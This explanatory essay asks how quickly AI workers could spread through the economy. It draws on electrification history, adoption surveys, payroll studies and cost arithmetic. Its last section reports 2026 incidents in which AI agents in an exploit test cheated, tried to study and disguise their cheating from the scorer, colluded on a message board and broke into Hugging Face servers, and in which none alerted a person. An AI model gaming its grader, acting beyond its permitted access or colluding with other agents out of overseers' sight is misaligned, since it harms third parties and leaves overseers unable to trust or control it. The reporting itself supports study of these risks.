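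The delay had a lot to do with factory layout. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains that in a steam-powered factory, one huge engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts and gears carried the power to each machine. Many owners first used electric motors to turn their existing shafts, an arrangement called group drive that left the layout unchanged. The large gains came with unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Owners could then place machines in the order of the work, and they changed jobs, training and the handling of materials to match. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that electricity reduced the energy needed to drive machinery, but that its more important effect was to let industry produce more with the same labour and equipment.

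*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared this history with the slow payoff from computers. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Computers supplied about 0.6% of the services that US businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990, according to estimates David cites. Yet total factor productivity grew by only 0.11% a year from 1988 to 1996. Part of the reason was that support, upkeep and the time staff spent learning to use a personal computer could bring the total cost of owning it to ten times its purchase price. Many firms also used their new computers as terminals for an old mainframe, much as factory owners had attached electric motors to old shafts.

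Households were no quicker to adopt new technologies. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, electric light and the personal computer each took about 30 years to reach half of homes.

David argued that the pace of adoption depends mainly on how hard it is to change everything around the new machine. He was replying to some economists who thought the comparison between computers and electricity was useless because computing had become cheaper so much faster. If he is right, even the 13-fold annual fall in the cost of AI that Epoch AI has measured may speed up adoption less than one would expect. But cheaper electricity may have mattered as much as better factories in the spread of electric motors. The real price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920, just before motors overtook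 the other sources of factory power.

David warned against using the comparison to forecast, and the same caution applies to AI. In 1990, he thought the comparison showed that it was too early to be disappointed in computers. He didn't think it showed how fast they would spread, or even that they would ever bring the expected benefits, because that depended on decisions people had yet to make.

### The case for treating AI as normal technology

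The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a stronger conclusion from this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They divide the process into invention (a new method, such as the language model), innovation (products that use the method), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (its wider spread, which may require new laws and new ways of organising firms). AI methods can improve very quickly while the economy changes slowly, because each later stage has its own speed limit.

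Safety is one limit on the speed of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, for example to assess criminal or insurance risk. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. When institutions adopt a complex model, they can fail to notice serious faults. A tool from the company Epic that predicted sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

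These examples are good evidence about decisions that can ruin someone's life, but weaker evidence about tasks such as matching invoices, where a mistake is usually easy to correct. Safety rules also sometimes come only after a technology is in wide use. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators introduced new curbs afterwards.

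Organisations also limit the speed of adoption. Much of what employees know is not written down, so AI may have to learn a job separately at each firm, and firms may not want to share their data with an AI company. Narayanan and Kapoor add in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI often speeds up a step that was not delaying the work. If AI matches an invoice in seconds but a manager still takes a week to approve it, the supplier gets paid no sooner.

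Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits on adoption are outside the AI, so those limits would remain even if AI kept improving and learned to improve itself. The AI Futures Project disagrees in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years, ending in systems so capable that today's judgements about what AI can't do would no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

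These limits apply mostly to AI companies' customers. An AI company needs no licence to have AI do its own research, and it has no old factory to rebuild. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against this, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test.

### Why AI workers might spread faster

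Aschenbrenner expects firms to find the drop-in AI worker easy to adopt because offices are already set up for remote employees, with logins, e-mail addresses, written instructions and managers. By contrast, factories built for steam had no place for a motor on every machine.

Replacing people one for one with AI workers could be very profitable even if firms never reorganised the office. An AI worker that replaces a clerk saves a wage, and labour receives about 60% of national income, whereas a motor that replaced a steam engine saved only some of the cost of power. Drop-in AI workers do resemble group drive, in which an electric motor replaced the steam engine but the factory layout stayed the same. The largest gains would therefore probably still have to wait for a redesign, but firms may not need those gains to justify adopting AI workers.

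AI workers can also be copied, which could speed adoption. Every factory had to buy and install its own motors and train its own workers. Once one AI clerk has learned how a firm deals with its suppliers, the firm can start ten more with the same knowledge. The next firm has different suppliers, so it can't use that knowledge, but it benefits if the developer has made the model better at learning new jobs. AI might also do much of the integration, by reading the firm's old records and writing the software that connects its systems.

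The history of the personal computer gives some reason to doubt that adoption would be fast. In the 1970s, many offices bought machines that did nothing but word processing. Personal computers replaced them in the 1980s because they were more flexible. But David explains that each firm had to adapt the general machine to its own tasks, and that the machine brought new tasks, such as maintaining file servers and company style sheets. A general-purpose AI worker could also need a lot of adapting. Human workers adapt themselves to a job, but the tests of whole jobs suggest that AI still does this poorly.

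The technology writer Daniel Miessler thinks the drop-in worker may have arrived. In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, he says he is 85% sure that Anthropic's product Claude Tag meets his definition of AGI, because an employer can install it and treat it like a knowledge worker. This is one person's impression and is weak evidence of how well the product does a job. But Miessler credits the change to a product that fits AI into a workplace rather than to a better model. If he is right, this supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between methods and products more than it supports their timescale of decades.

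### What would tell the two cases apart?

Narayanan and Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project published a joint statement in *Asterisk* in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual economic growth, while the AI Futures Project's members expect AI to transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating rapidly once AI automates AI research. People could eventually tell from economic growth who was right, but probably too late to prepare.

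A better test would follow firms that take on an AI worker without changing how they operate. Researchers could record the hours staff spend setting it up and supervising it, and whether it still does the job after six months. If the drop-in argument is right, those hours should fall sharply with each new model, and a firm with untidy records and 20-year-old software should do nearly as well as a new one. If AI is spreading like electricity, the hours should stay high, and most of the gains should go to new firms or those that rebuild their work around AI.

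User counts are much less informative, because they include people who only try a product. AI as Normal Technology notes that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The staffing of AI companies may be a better sign. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them deploy AI. A true drop-in worker would require far fewer such engineers per customer.

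According to a commenter on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026.

### What a finished task costs

An employer choosing between a clerk and an AI worker needs to compare the cost of a finished, checked task, which for the AI includes more than the price of running the model.

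Suppose a clerk costs a manufacturer $40 an hour, including payroll taxes, and takes 30 minutes to resolve a disputed invoice. Each dispute costs $20. An AI worker costs $2 per attempt and resolves 80% of disputes correctly. A person spends 6 minutes checking each result, which costs $4, and the clerk redoes the failures from the beginning at $20 each. On average, a resolved dispute costs $2 + $4 + (20% × $20) = $10, half as much as before.

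Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Cost of a resolved dispute |
|---|---|
| Clerk alone | $20.00 |
| AI at $2 an attempt, 80% right, 6-minute check | $10.00 |
| AI price falls to $0.20 an attempt | $8.20 |
| Check takes 3 minutes | $8.00 |
| AI gets 95% right | $7.00 |
| AI gets only 50% right | $16.00 |

Halving the time a person needs to check the AI's work would save more than a tenfold fall in the AI's price. Even if the AI were free, a cost of $8 would remain. This is one reason very rapid falls in the price of AI needn't lead to equally rapid adoption.

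The example assumes that the checker catches every mistake. If the checker misses an error in one dispute in a hundred, and each missed error costs $500, such as a payment to a fraudster, the average cost per dispute rises by about $5. The clerk makes expensive mistakes as well, so the employer has to compare the cost of the AI's mistakes with the cost of the clerk's. For a task where one error could cost millions, that difference might determine whether the employer replaces the worker.

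The firm also has to pay to set the system up. If setup costs $50,000 and the system saves $10 per dispute, the firm recovers its money after 5,000 disputes. That would take six months for a company with 10,000 disputes a year and ten years for one with 500. Large employers would therefore adopt first, and many small ones would wait for an accounting service that spreads the cost over many customers. The drop-in argument amounts to a prediction that the $50,000 will fall to about the cost of training a new employee.

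### Is a finished task getting cheaper?

The trend in AI's cost depends on whether one tracks the same task over time or the hardest task AI can do at each point. Epoch AI's 13-fold figure is for a fixed level of performance, so a firm that uses AI to process invoices should see a similar fall in cost if its invoices are no harder than last year's. But the newest and hardest tasks can cost more than any AI did before, because developers let models compute for longer on them. The rising spending limits in the tests on freelance projects are an example.

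Both trends can continue together. If they do, AI would quickly become cheap for routine clerical work but stay expensive for work it had only just learned to do, such as running a long project. Employers would automate some tasks long before it was profitable to automate whole jobs.

However, neither trend includes the cost of failed attempts or human checking at an ordinary employer. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score can fall to one-thirteenth while a person still needs six minutes to check each dispute. The most useful figure would be the total amount firms pay for the same completed piece of work, tracked from year to year.

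### Chips and electricity

Even if AI workers were cheaper than people at every task, there might not be enough of them. By the estimates described earlier, all the world's AI chips could run very roughly 100 to 160 million AI workers, but much of that capacity isn't for sale. Inference Magazine guessed that AI companies would use about 60% of their computing power to serve customers, but Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If every chip owner used 27% of its capacity this way, employers could hire about 27 to 43 million AI workers. That is less than 1% of the world's working-age population, although each AI worker could work around the clock.

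That limit would probably not last long. The stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would be 36 times as large in three years, enough to run roughly a billion AI workers. More efficient software would raise that number, and systems that need more computing power per task would lower it. A shortage of chips could therefore delay wide deployment by a few years, but is unlikely to delay it by the four decades that factories took.

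Limited electricity supply could prolong the delay. Chips need data centres and power, and both require permits, grid connections and the consent of local authorities. Producing more chips would not speed up any of this. If these requirements limited growth to 1.5-fold a year, the same 36-fold increase would take almost nine years.

While chips are scarce, developers can sell to whoever pays most. An AI worker that could replace either a programmer at $100 an hour or a clerk at $40 will go to a software firm first. Shortages would also keep prices up, so customers might benefit little from the fall in developers' costs.

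### Licences, liability and dismissal

In many professions the law requires a licensed person. An AI system can draft a prescription, a court filing or an audit opinion, but a doctor, lawyer or auditor has to sign it, so the practice can't be fully automated. But licensing laws don't set how many people must help prepare the work. If one lawyer can responsibly sign the work of twenty AI assistants, a firm can legally do without most of its junior lawyers.

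How many AI assistants one professional can supervise depends largely on liability. A doctor who approves an AI's wrong diagnosis may be liable for malpractice, so she has a strong reason to check it carefully. AI as Normal Technology counts malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation as overlapping protections against careless use. An ordinary employer can't discipline or sue its AI clerk when a payment goes missing, so it has to bear the loss, insure against it, or persuade the developer to accept some of it in the contract.

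Inference Magazine expects humans to stay in charge of teams of AI agents, because of liability and because people do parts of many jobs face to face. It calls this "a promotion for everyone" and does not expect large job losses. It also expects AI to add 3 to 9% a year to economic growth, probably towards the lower end, which would be fast by historical standards but not explosive. But the promotion might not reach everyone. If each of a firm's ten clerks could manage nine AI clerks and the number of invoices stayed the same, the firm would not need all ten.

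Liability law, which has slowed the adoption of AI in medicine, could also begin to speed it up. If AI became clearly better than doctors at reading X-rays, a patient might sue a hospital for not using it.

Dismissal rules protect people who already have jobs. Many European countries require notice, severance pay or consultation with employees before large layoffs, which makes it more expensive to replace staff with AI. But employers can often avoid dismissals by not replacing people who leave. If 10% of a firm's clerks leave each year and it replaces none, it will have about 41% fewer after five years. These rules may therefore do more to slow the loss of existing jobs than to help young people find their first one.

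In September 2026, California adopted a narrower rule that banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. A rule like this protects employees from being fired by software with no person to appeal to. It still allows a human manager to dismiss a clerk because AI can do the clerk's work, so it should have little effect on how fast AI workers spread. Laws that reserve a task for people, or make employers pay more for replacing them, would slow adoption much more directly.

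### Pressure from competitors

Few firms can take forty years to make a change that their rivals make in five. If one wholesaler halves the cost of its back office and lowers its prices, the others have to follow or lose customers. New firms can move fastest because they can design their work around AI from the start. Adoption could therefore speed up even if most existing companies never learned to reorganise, because they would shrink as newcomers took their customers.

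Competition speeds up adoption less when no organization can change alone. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. Any replacement has to work for many airports and airlines at once, and air traffic control has no rivals that could take its business. Courts, schools and tax offices are in a similar position.

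Widespread adoption also doesn't guarantee that society gains much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI in legal services to lead to an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit use it to write ten times as many documents, neither becomes more likely to win, but a side that stopped would be at a disadvantage. AI could spread quickly through such a profession and make people depend on it while barely raising measured productivity.

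Competition between countries may also weaken rules that protect jobs. If a government requires a licensed accountant to approve every set of books, companies may send the work abroad, since an AI clerk can do it from a data centre anywhere. Rules for nurses and electricians are harder to escape because the work has to happen where the patient or building is. Governments may relax rules too for fear of falling behind a rival power, especially in defence and AI research. The rules are therefore likely to give the least protection to work done on a computer, which human-level AI could take over first.

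## What surveys and payroll data show about adoption and jobs

Employers have had four years to use generative AI since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Surveys and payroll records from those years show how widely it has spread and whether it has replaced workers. They mostly cover AI that assists people, since no employer has yet had access to a human-level AI worker.

### How many firms use AI

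The best regular measure for the United States is a Census Bureau survey that asks a representative sample of firms every two weeks whether they use AI. About 18% did in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026.

Earlier figures from the survey are much lower, but they are based on a different question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A manufacturer that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could have answered no to the first question and yes to the second. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 on the old question alone.

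Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22% of firms surveyed around the end of 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and about that share turned out to be using it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the expected share between 20% and 23% in the surveys up to May 2026. Few firms that weren't already using AI were therefore planning to start soon.

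The 18% of firms that used AI employed 32% of workers, because large firms adopt it more often. In a separate survey that Allen cites, about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Employees of adopting firms could account for at most 32 percentage points of that, so some people were probably using chatbots at firms whose managers reported no AI.

None of these figures measures replacement. A firm may count as an AI user because one accounts clerk asked a chatbot to make a reminder to a supplier more polite, and a firm that has replaced nine of its ten clerks with AI also counts as one user.

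In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion said their company was scaling up its use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. A company counts even if it is scaling agents in only one department. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, no more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single function. The share was highest in IT, and it was 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

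Eight in ten of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year before. The gap may exist because workers overestimate the time they save, as METR's programmers did, because firms have no profitable use for that time, or because firms pass the savings on to customers. Respondents whose company's gain from AI grew from 1% of profits to 5% would answer yes in both years, so the flat share doesn't prove that the gains were flat.

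### More code, but not much more software

AI should have raised output most in programming, and programmers leave detailed records of their work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests its engineers merged each month, to be reached within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check before it joins the shared code.

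The company roughly reached the target in April 2026, after ten months. To find out how much of the rise came from AI, He and colleagues used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. They compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. This removes the effects of lasting differences between fast and slow programmers and of anything that affected the whole company at once. But developers chose when to start, and if someone began using AI just as a busy project started, AI would look more effective than it was.

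Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as the developer used it more. Under the strictest controls, the total gain was about 50%. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase, and pull requests became larger, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The gain was largest in newer parts of the code and barely present in the oldest. This is some evidence against the drop-in argument, which implies that a system's age should make little difference.

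The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI to succeed. It paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues regard their result as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

The extra code doubled the number of pull requests per reviewer, and automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not have to undo changes more often than before, so the lighter checking had done no obvious damage by April 2026.

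Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, to the point where users could download a program. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. After developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, their output compared with what it would otherwise have been was:

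| Stage of work | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at nearly every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains at each step, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI's output and this human work, so neither can easily replace the other. If the two had equal weight at a given step, doubling the AI's output would raise the step's output by about 21%, and unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%.

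They also found that developers were publishing more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but that people's total use of new apps in the three months after release had not risen in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to discover them, and the data can't show which.

The count of releases probably misses some benefits. A release may contain more features than it used to, and the study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. Still, the results help explain how workers can report large gains while profits hardly move. They also suggest that before AI could replace programmers outright, it would have to check the code and decide what to release as well as write it. The estimate of 0.25 would then no longer apply, because it describes a process in which people still do the checking and make those decisions.

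### Fewer jobs for young workers

The strongest evidence that AI has affected employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They use records from ADP, which handles payroll for employers of over 26 million Americans. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, at firms that used ADP throughout January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compare how employment in each group has changed since ChatGPT's release.

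Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. If it had grown as fast in the exposed jobs, there would have been 110 young workers in June 2026 for every 100 in November 2022, instead of 89. That is a shortfall of 21 out of 110, or 19%, compared with 15% on data up to July 2025.

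Experienced workers show no such gap. In the most exposed jobs, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Employment across the sample rose by about 6%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread job losses. Workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them had exposed jobs, so the shortfall is at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample.

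Firms have mostly hired fewer young people and have not dismissed more of them. Since 2022, young workers have left or lost jobs exposed to AI less often. This fits the fact that employers can easily shrink a department by not replacing people who leave. Much of AI's effect could therefore fall on people who are never hired, and layoff counts don't include them.

Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Employment of young workers fell in jobs where people mostly hand tasks over. It did not fall in the same way in jobs where people mostly work with the model, and older workers in those jobs did slightly better than elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can more easily replace knowledge from textbooks than knowledge from practice. An experienced accounts clerk's memory of which supplier bills twice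 for freight is knowledge from practice. Rohde warns that a firm that stops hiring beginners may eventually lose this kind of knowledge.

### How far can the payroll records be trusted?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal. One reason for caution is that the most exposed occupations also employ many graduates. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs falls from 18 to 9 percentage points. The smaller figure is the better estimate if something else hurt graduate jobs, such as the pandemic's effect on students. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

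The ADP sample may also be unusual, since it contains few very small firms. In a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only about 2 points by 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP records for the same period. The two sources show similar gaps, both more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration. If young people were finding exposed jobs at firms outside the sample, the payroll records would overstate the national loss.

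Some of the decline in jobs exposed to AI began before ChatGPT. These jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic and then lost ground. Since mid-2020, they have fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed jobs. About 13 of those points only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and left them well below their pre-pandemic position, which a return to normal can't explain.

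### Remote work as a rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. According to Fortune (2026), the share of new hires that went to early-career workers fell 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries.

Lambert and Schindler point out that the jobs most exposed to AI are often the ones people can do from home. If a study measures only AI exposure, any effect of remote work will look like an effect of AI. They therefore include both when comparing how hiring changed across occupations, regions and firms, and find that the fall in junior hiring is more closely linked to remote work. A firm might have less use for beginners if nobody is in the office to teach them.

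The timing supports this view. The economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began to decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. A New York Fed analysis, described in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), also found that companies had become less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done remotely. It found that AI didn't explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment.

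Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that adjusting for remote work reduces their gap only from 18 to 15 points. Young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that people usually can't do from home, such as bank teller and bookkeeping clerk. When they repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on payroll records, exposure to AI still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They think the disagreement comes mainly from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements, and they define junior hires by role instead of age.

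The early start of the decline is good evidence that AI didn't cause all of it. It is weaker evidence about the later years, because the gap kept widening into 2026, long after the switch to remote work. The two causes may also work together, since offices that learned to manage beginners remotely have done some of the preparation for AI workers. Deming argues that remote work broke junior jobs into separate, written-down tasks that a machine could then take over.

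Unemployment figures don't settle whether AI is affecting hiring. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. That increase is far from a collapse. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) argues that AI probably isn't responsible, because unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are less likely to have jobs exposed to AI. But the gap in the payroll records also appears in exposed occupations with few graduates. Unemployment figures can also miss an effect on hiring, because a graduate who can't find an office job may work in a shop or go back to university.

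A better design would compare employers or workers who use AI with similar ones who don't. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this with Danish records in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on pay or working hours. This design links outcomes to AI use by particular workers and employers, whereas the payroll study has data on use only for whole occupations and states. But the design can miss jobs that firms never advertised, and early adopters may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring. The Danish study also predates the agents of 2026.

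Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't make this comparison because ADP hides the names of the firms, so they compared states by how much people there used Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states that used it most, and the decline was smallest in the states that used it least. This is consistent with an effect of AI, though heavy users of AI probably also do more remote work.

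### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026) reports that companies blamed AI for 101,743 cuts in the first half of 2026, or 23% of all announced cuts. Interfax's *Число увольнений в компаниях США в январе-ноябре упало до минимума* (2026) reports a further 20,992 in November. Companies therefore blamed AI for at least 122,700 cuts from January to November, more than twice the 54,836 that Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts As Layoffs Surge* (2026) gives for all of 2025.

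The share of announced job cuts that companies attributed to AI varied widely from month to month. It rose from 7% in January to 40% in May, and companies then rarely cited AI for three months. By October, economic conditions had overtaken AI as the main reason for the year's cuts, according to The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026). AI's share was back at 28% in November. Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71% e atingem maior nível* (2026) reports that insurers and makers of consumer products were by then citing AI, as well as technology companies. A few large announcements could produce these swings, but steady replacement of workers probably would not.

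These numbers are small for the US economy, where employers added a net 172,000 jobs in May alone. Announced cuts for all reasons were 41% lower in the first 11 months of 2026 than a year earlier. CME Group (2026) warns that the count covers announcements and doesn't separate layoffs planned for the near future from later ones.

Companies may also have reason to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because investors are likely to prefer hearing about automation to hearing about weak sales. The researcher Fabian Stephany, quoted in Outlook Business, doubted that the layoffs reflected real gains in efficiency and suspected that companies were using AI "to make good excuses". But Challenger's count also omits posts that firms quietly leave unfilled because of AI, so it could exaggerate AI's part in layoffs and still miss most of its effect on jobs.

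Individual companies sometimes make much bolder claims. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI agents had allowed the company to cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. If AI did the work of those 4,000 people, this is one of the clearest cases of replacement so far, and it shows that a firm can cut a large part of a department without automating all of it. But Salesforce sells AI agents, so the claim also promotes its product. The figures don't show how many of the 4,000 moved to other posts or how well customers were served afterwards. Outsiders could learn more by checking whether the company later filled similar jobs again, perhaps under different titles or through contractors.

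### How fast is this, and could it suddenly speed up?

The Census figures rose by four percentage points in eight months. If adoption keeps rising by four points every eight months, half of American firms will use AI in early 2031. If it keeps growing by the same percentage instead, that will happen in the spring of 2029. Either would be quick compared with electric motors, which took about forty years to supply half of the power in factories. These measures differ, though, because the motors were running the factories' machines, while a firm can count as an AI user if it uses one chatbot.

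Replacement is much slower than adoption. The shortfall in young workers' jobs grew by four percentage points in 11 months. At that pace, it would reach about 36% by mid-2030. If older workers remained unaffected, that would be only about 2% of all jobs in the payroll sample. On these trends, no economy would depend on AI workers by 2030 in the way that the arguments about takeover and gradual disempowerment require.

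But these trends reflect the AI that employers have had so far. The payroll records end in June 2026, before the best score on the Remote Labor Index jumped to 41%, so they can't show how that jump will affect jobs.

A steady improvement in AI could also cause a sudden change in employment. If an AI clerk gets 90% of invoices right, a person has to check every one, so the firm saves some time but keeps most of its staff. If a new model gets 99.9% right, checking a small sample may be enough, and one person can oversee the work of many AI clerks. Most of the jobs would then become unnecessary at about the same time, even though the new model was no bigger an improvement than earlier ones. Firms that already use AI would have the accounts, contracts and connections to their own systems, so they could switch within days.

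At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI's share of pull requests rose from almost nothing to about 90% by April 2026, and it rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Developers started using better models quickly, but their output climbed gradually over months, and the researchers couldn't attribute separate gains to the different models.

If a sharp change does come, payroll data should show it sooner than surveys of AI use. Employment among experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI would begin to fall, and firms would start dismissing people instead of just hiring fewer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues update their figures every month, so a large change could show up within a few months.

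## Incidents in which AI agents acted without permission

In 2026, AI agents at several organisations did things that nobody had authorised, mostly during tests of their hacking skills. These incidents are evidence on two assumptions behind the fear that AI workers could take over by sheer numbers: that copies of an AI would act together without being told to, and that people would react too slowly.

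### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incident began when OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use it to obtain a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help on an internal system where other agents could read it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were writing to one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts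 AI models and data.

These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to cheat that gave them the correct answers. But they had read a published description of the test and believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got those answers. So they set out to learn how the scorer worked and to disguise their cheating, hoping Hugging Face's private data would contain clues. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly for this reason, rather than to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer.

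The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers during the attack and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other data. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that they had tampered with the company's public models and datasets.

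### How the agents worked together

The agents divided up the work. One agent with a large computing budget took over the notes of another whose budget was running out, and while it was active it handed out about a tenth of all assignments. Agents claimed ownership of shared projects, asked others to wait, and vetoed plans they thought unwise. These attempts to coordinate often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and then went ahead, and some agents overwrote each other's work.

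Some agents also ended their attempts early, or ran experiments that could ruin their own task, because the results might help other agents. This is evidence against the idea that copies have no reason to cooperate if each only wants a high score for itself. However, several of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances of success, so they were giving up little.

Nobody asked the agents to cooperate outside their tasks, and OpenAI thinks this unauthorised cooperation came from their training. The company had trained the internal research model behind about 95% of the activity to be persistent and to work with other agents. AI office workers would probably need similar training, because their jobs would involve working with colleagues.

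Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents found the message board. Of 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. They generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One noted this in its reasoning, then decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

OpenAI reports that some agents refused to take part. But when Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a person, they found between three and six, and none of them did. That matters because a large conspiracy is less frightening if even a few members would report it. Some agents saw no obvious way to contact a person, which developers could easily change. Others thought that reporting wasn't their job or raised the matter on the message board instead.

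### Other incidents in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

These cases show that acting outside the assigned task isn't limited to one model or one company. They are much weaker evidence of how often it happens, because organisations report incidents but not uneventful work. The UK figures do include the runs in which nothing went wrong, which were 112 out of 122.

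They are also weaker evidence of coordination, because an agent acting alone can exceed its instructions. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, but the Hugging Face case is the only one of these in which hundreds of agents are known to have joined a single attack.

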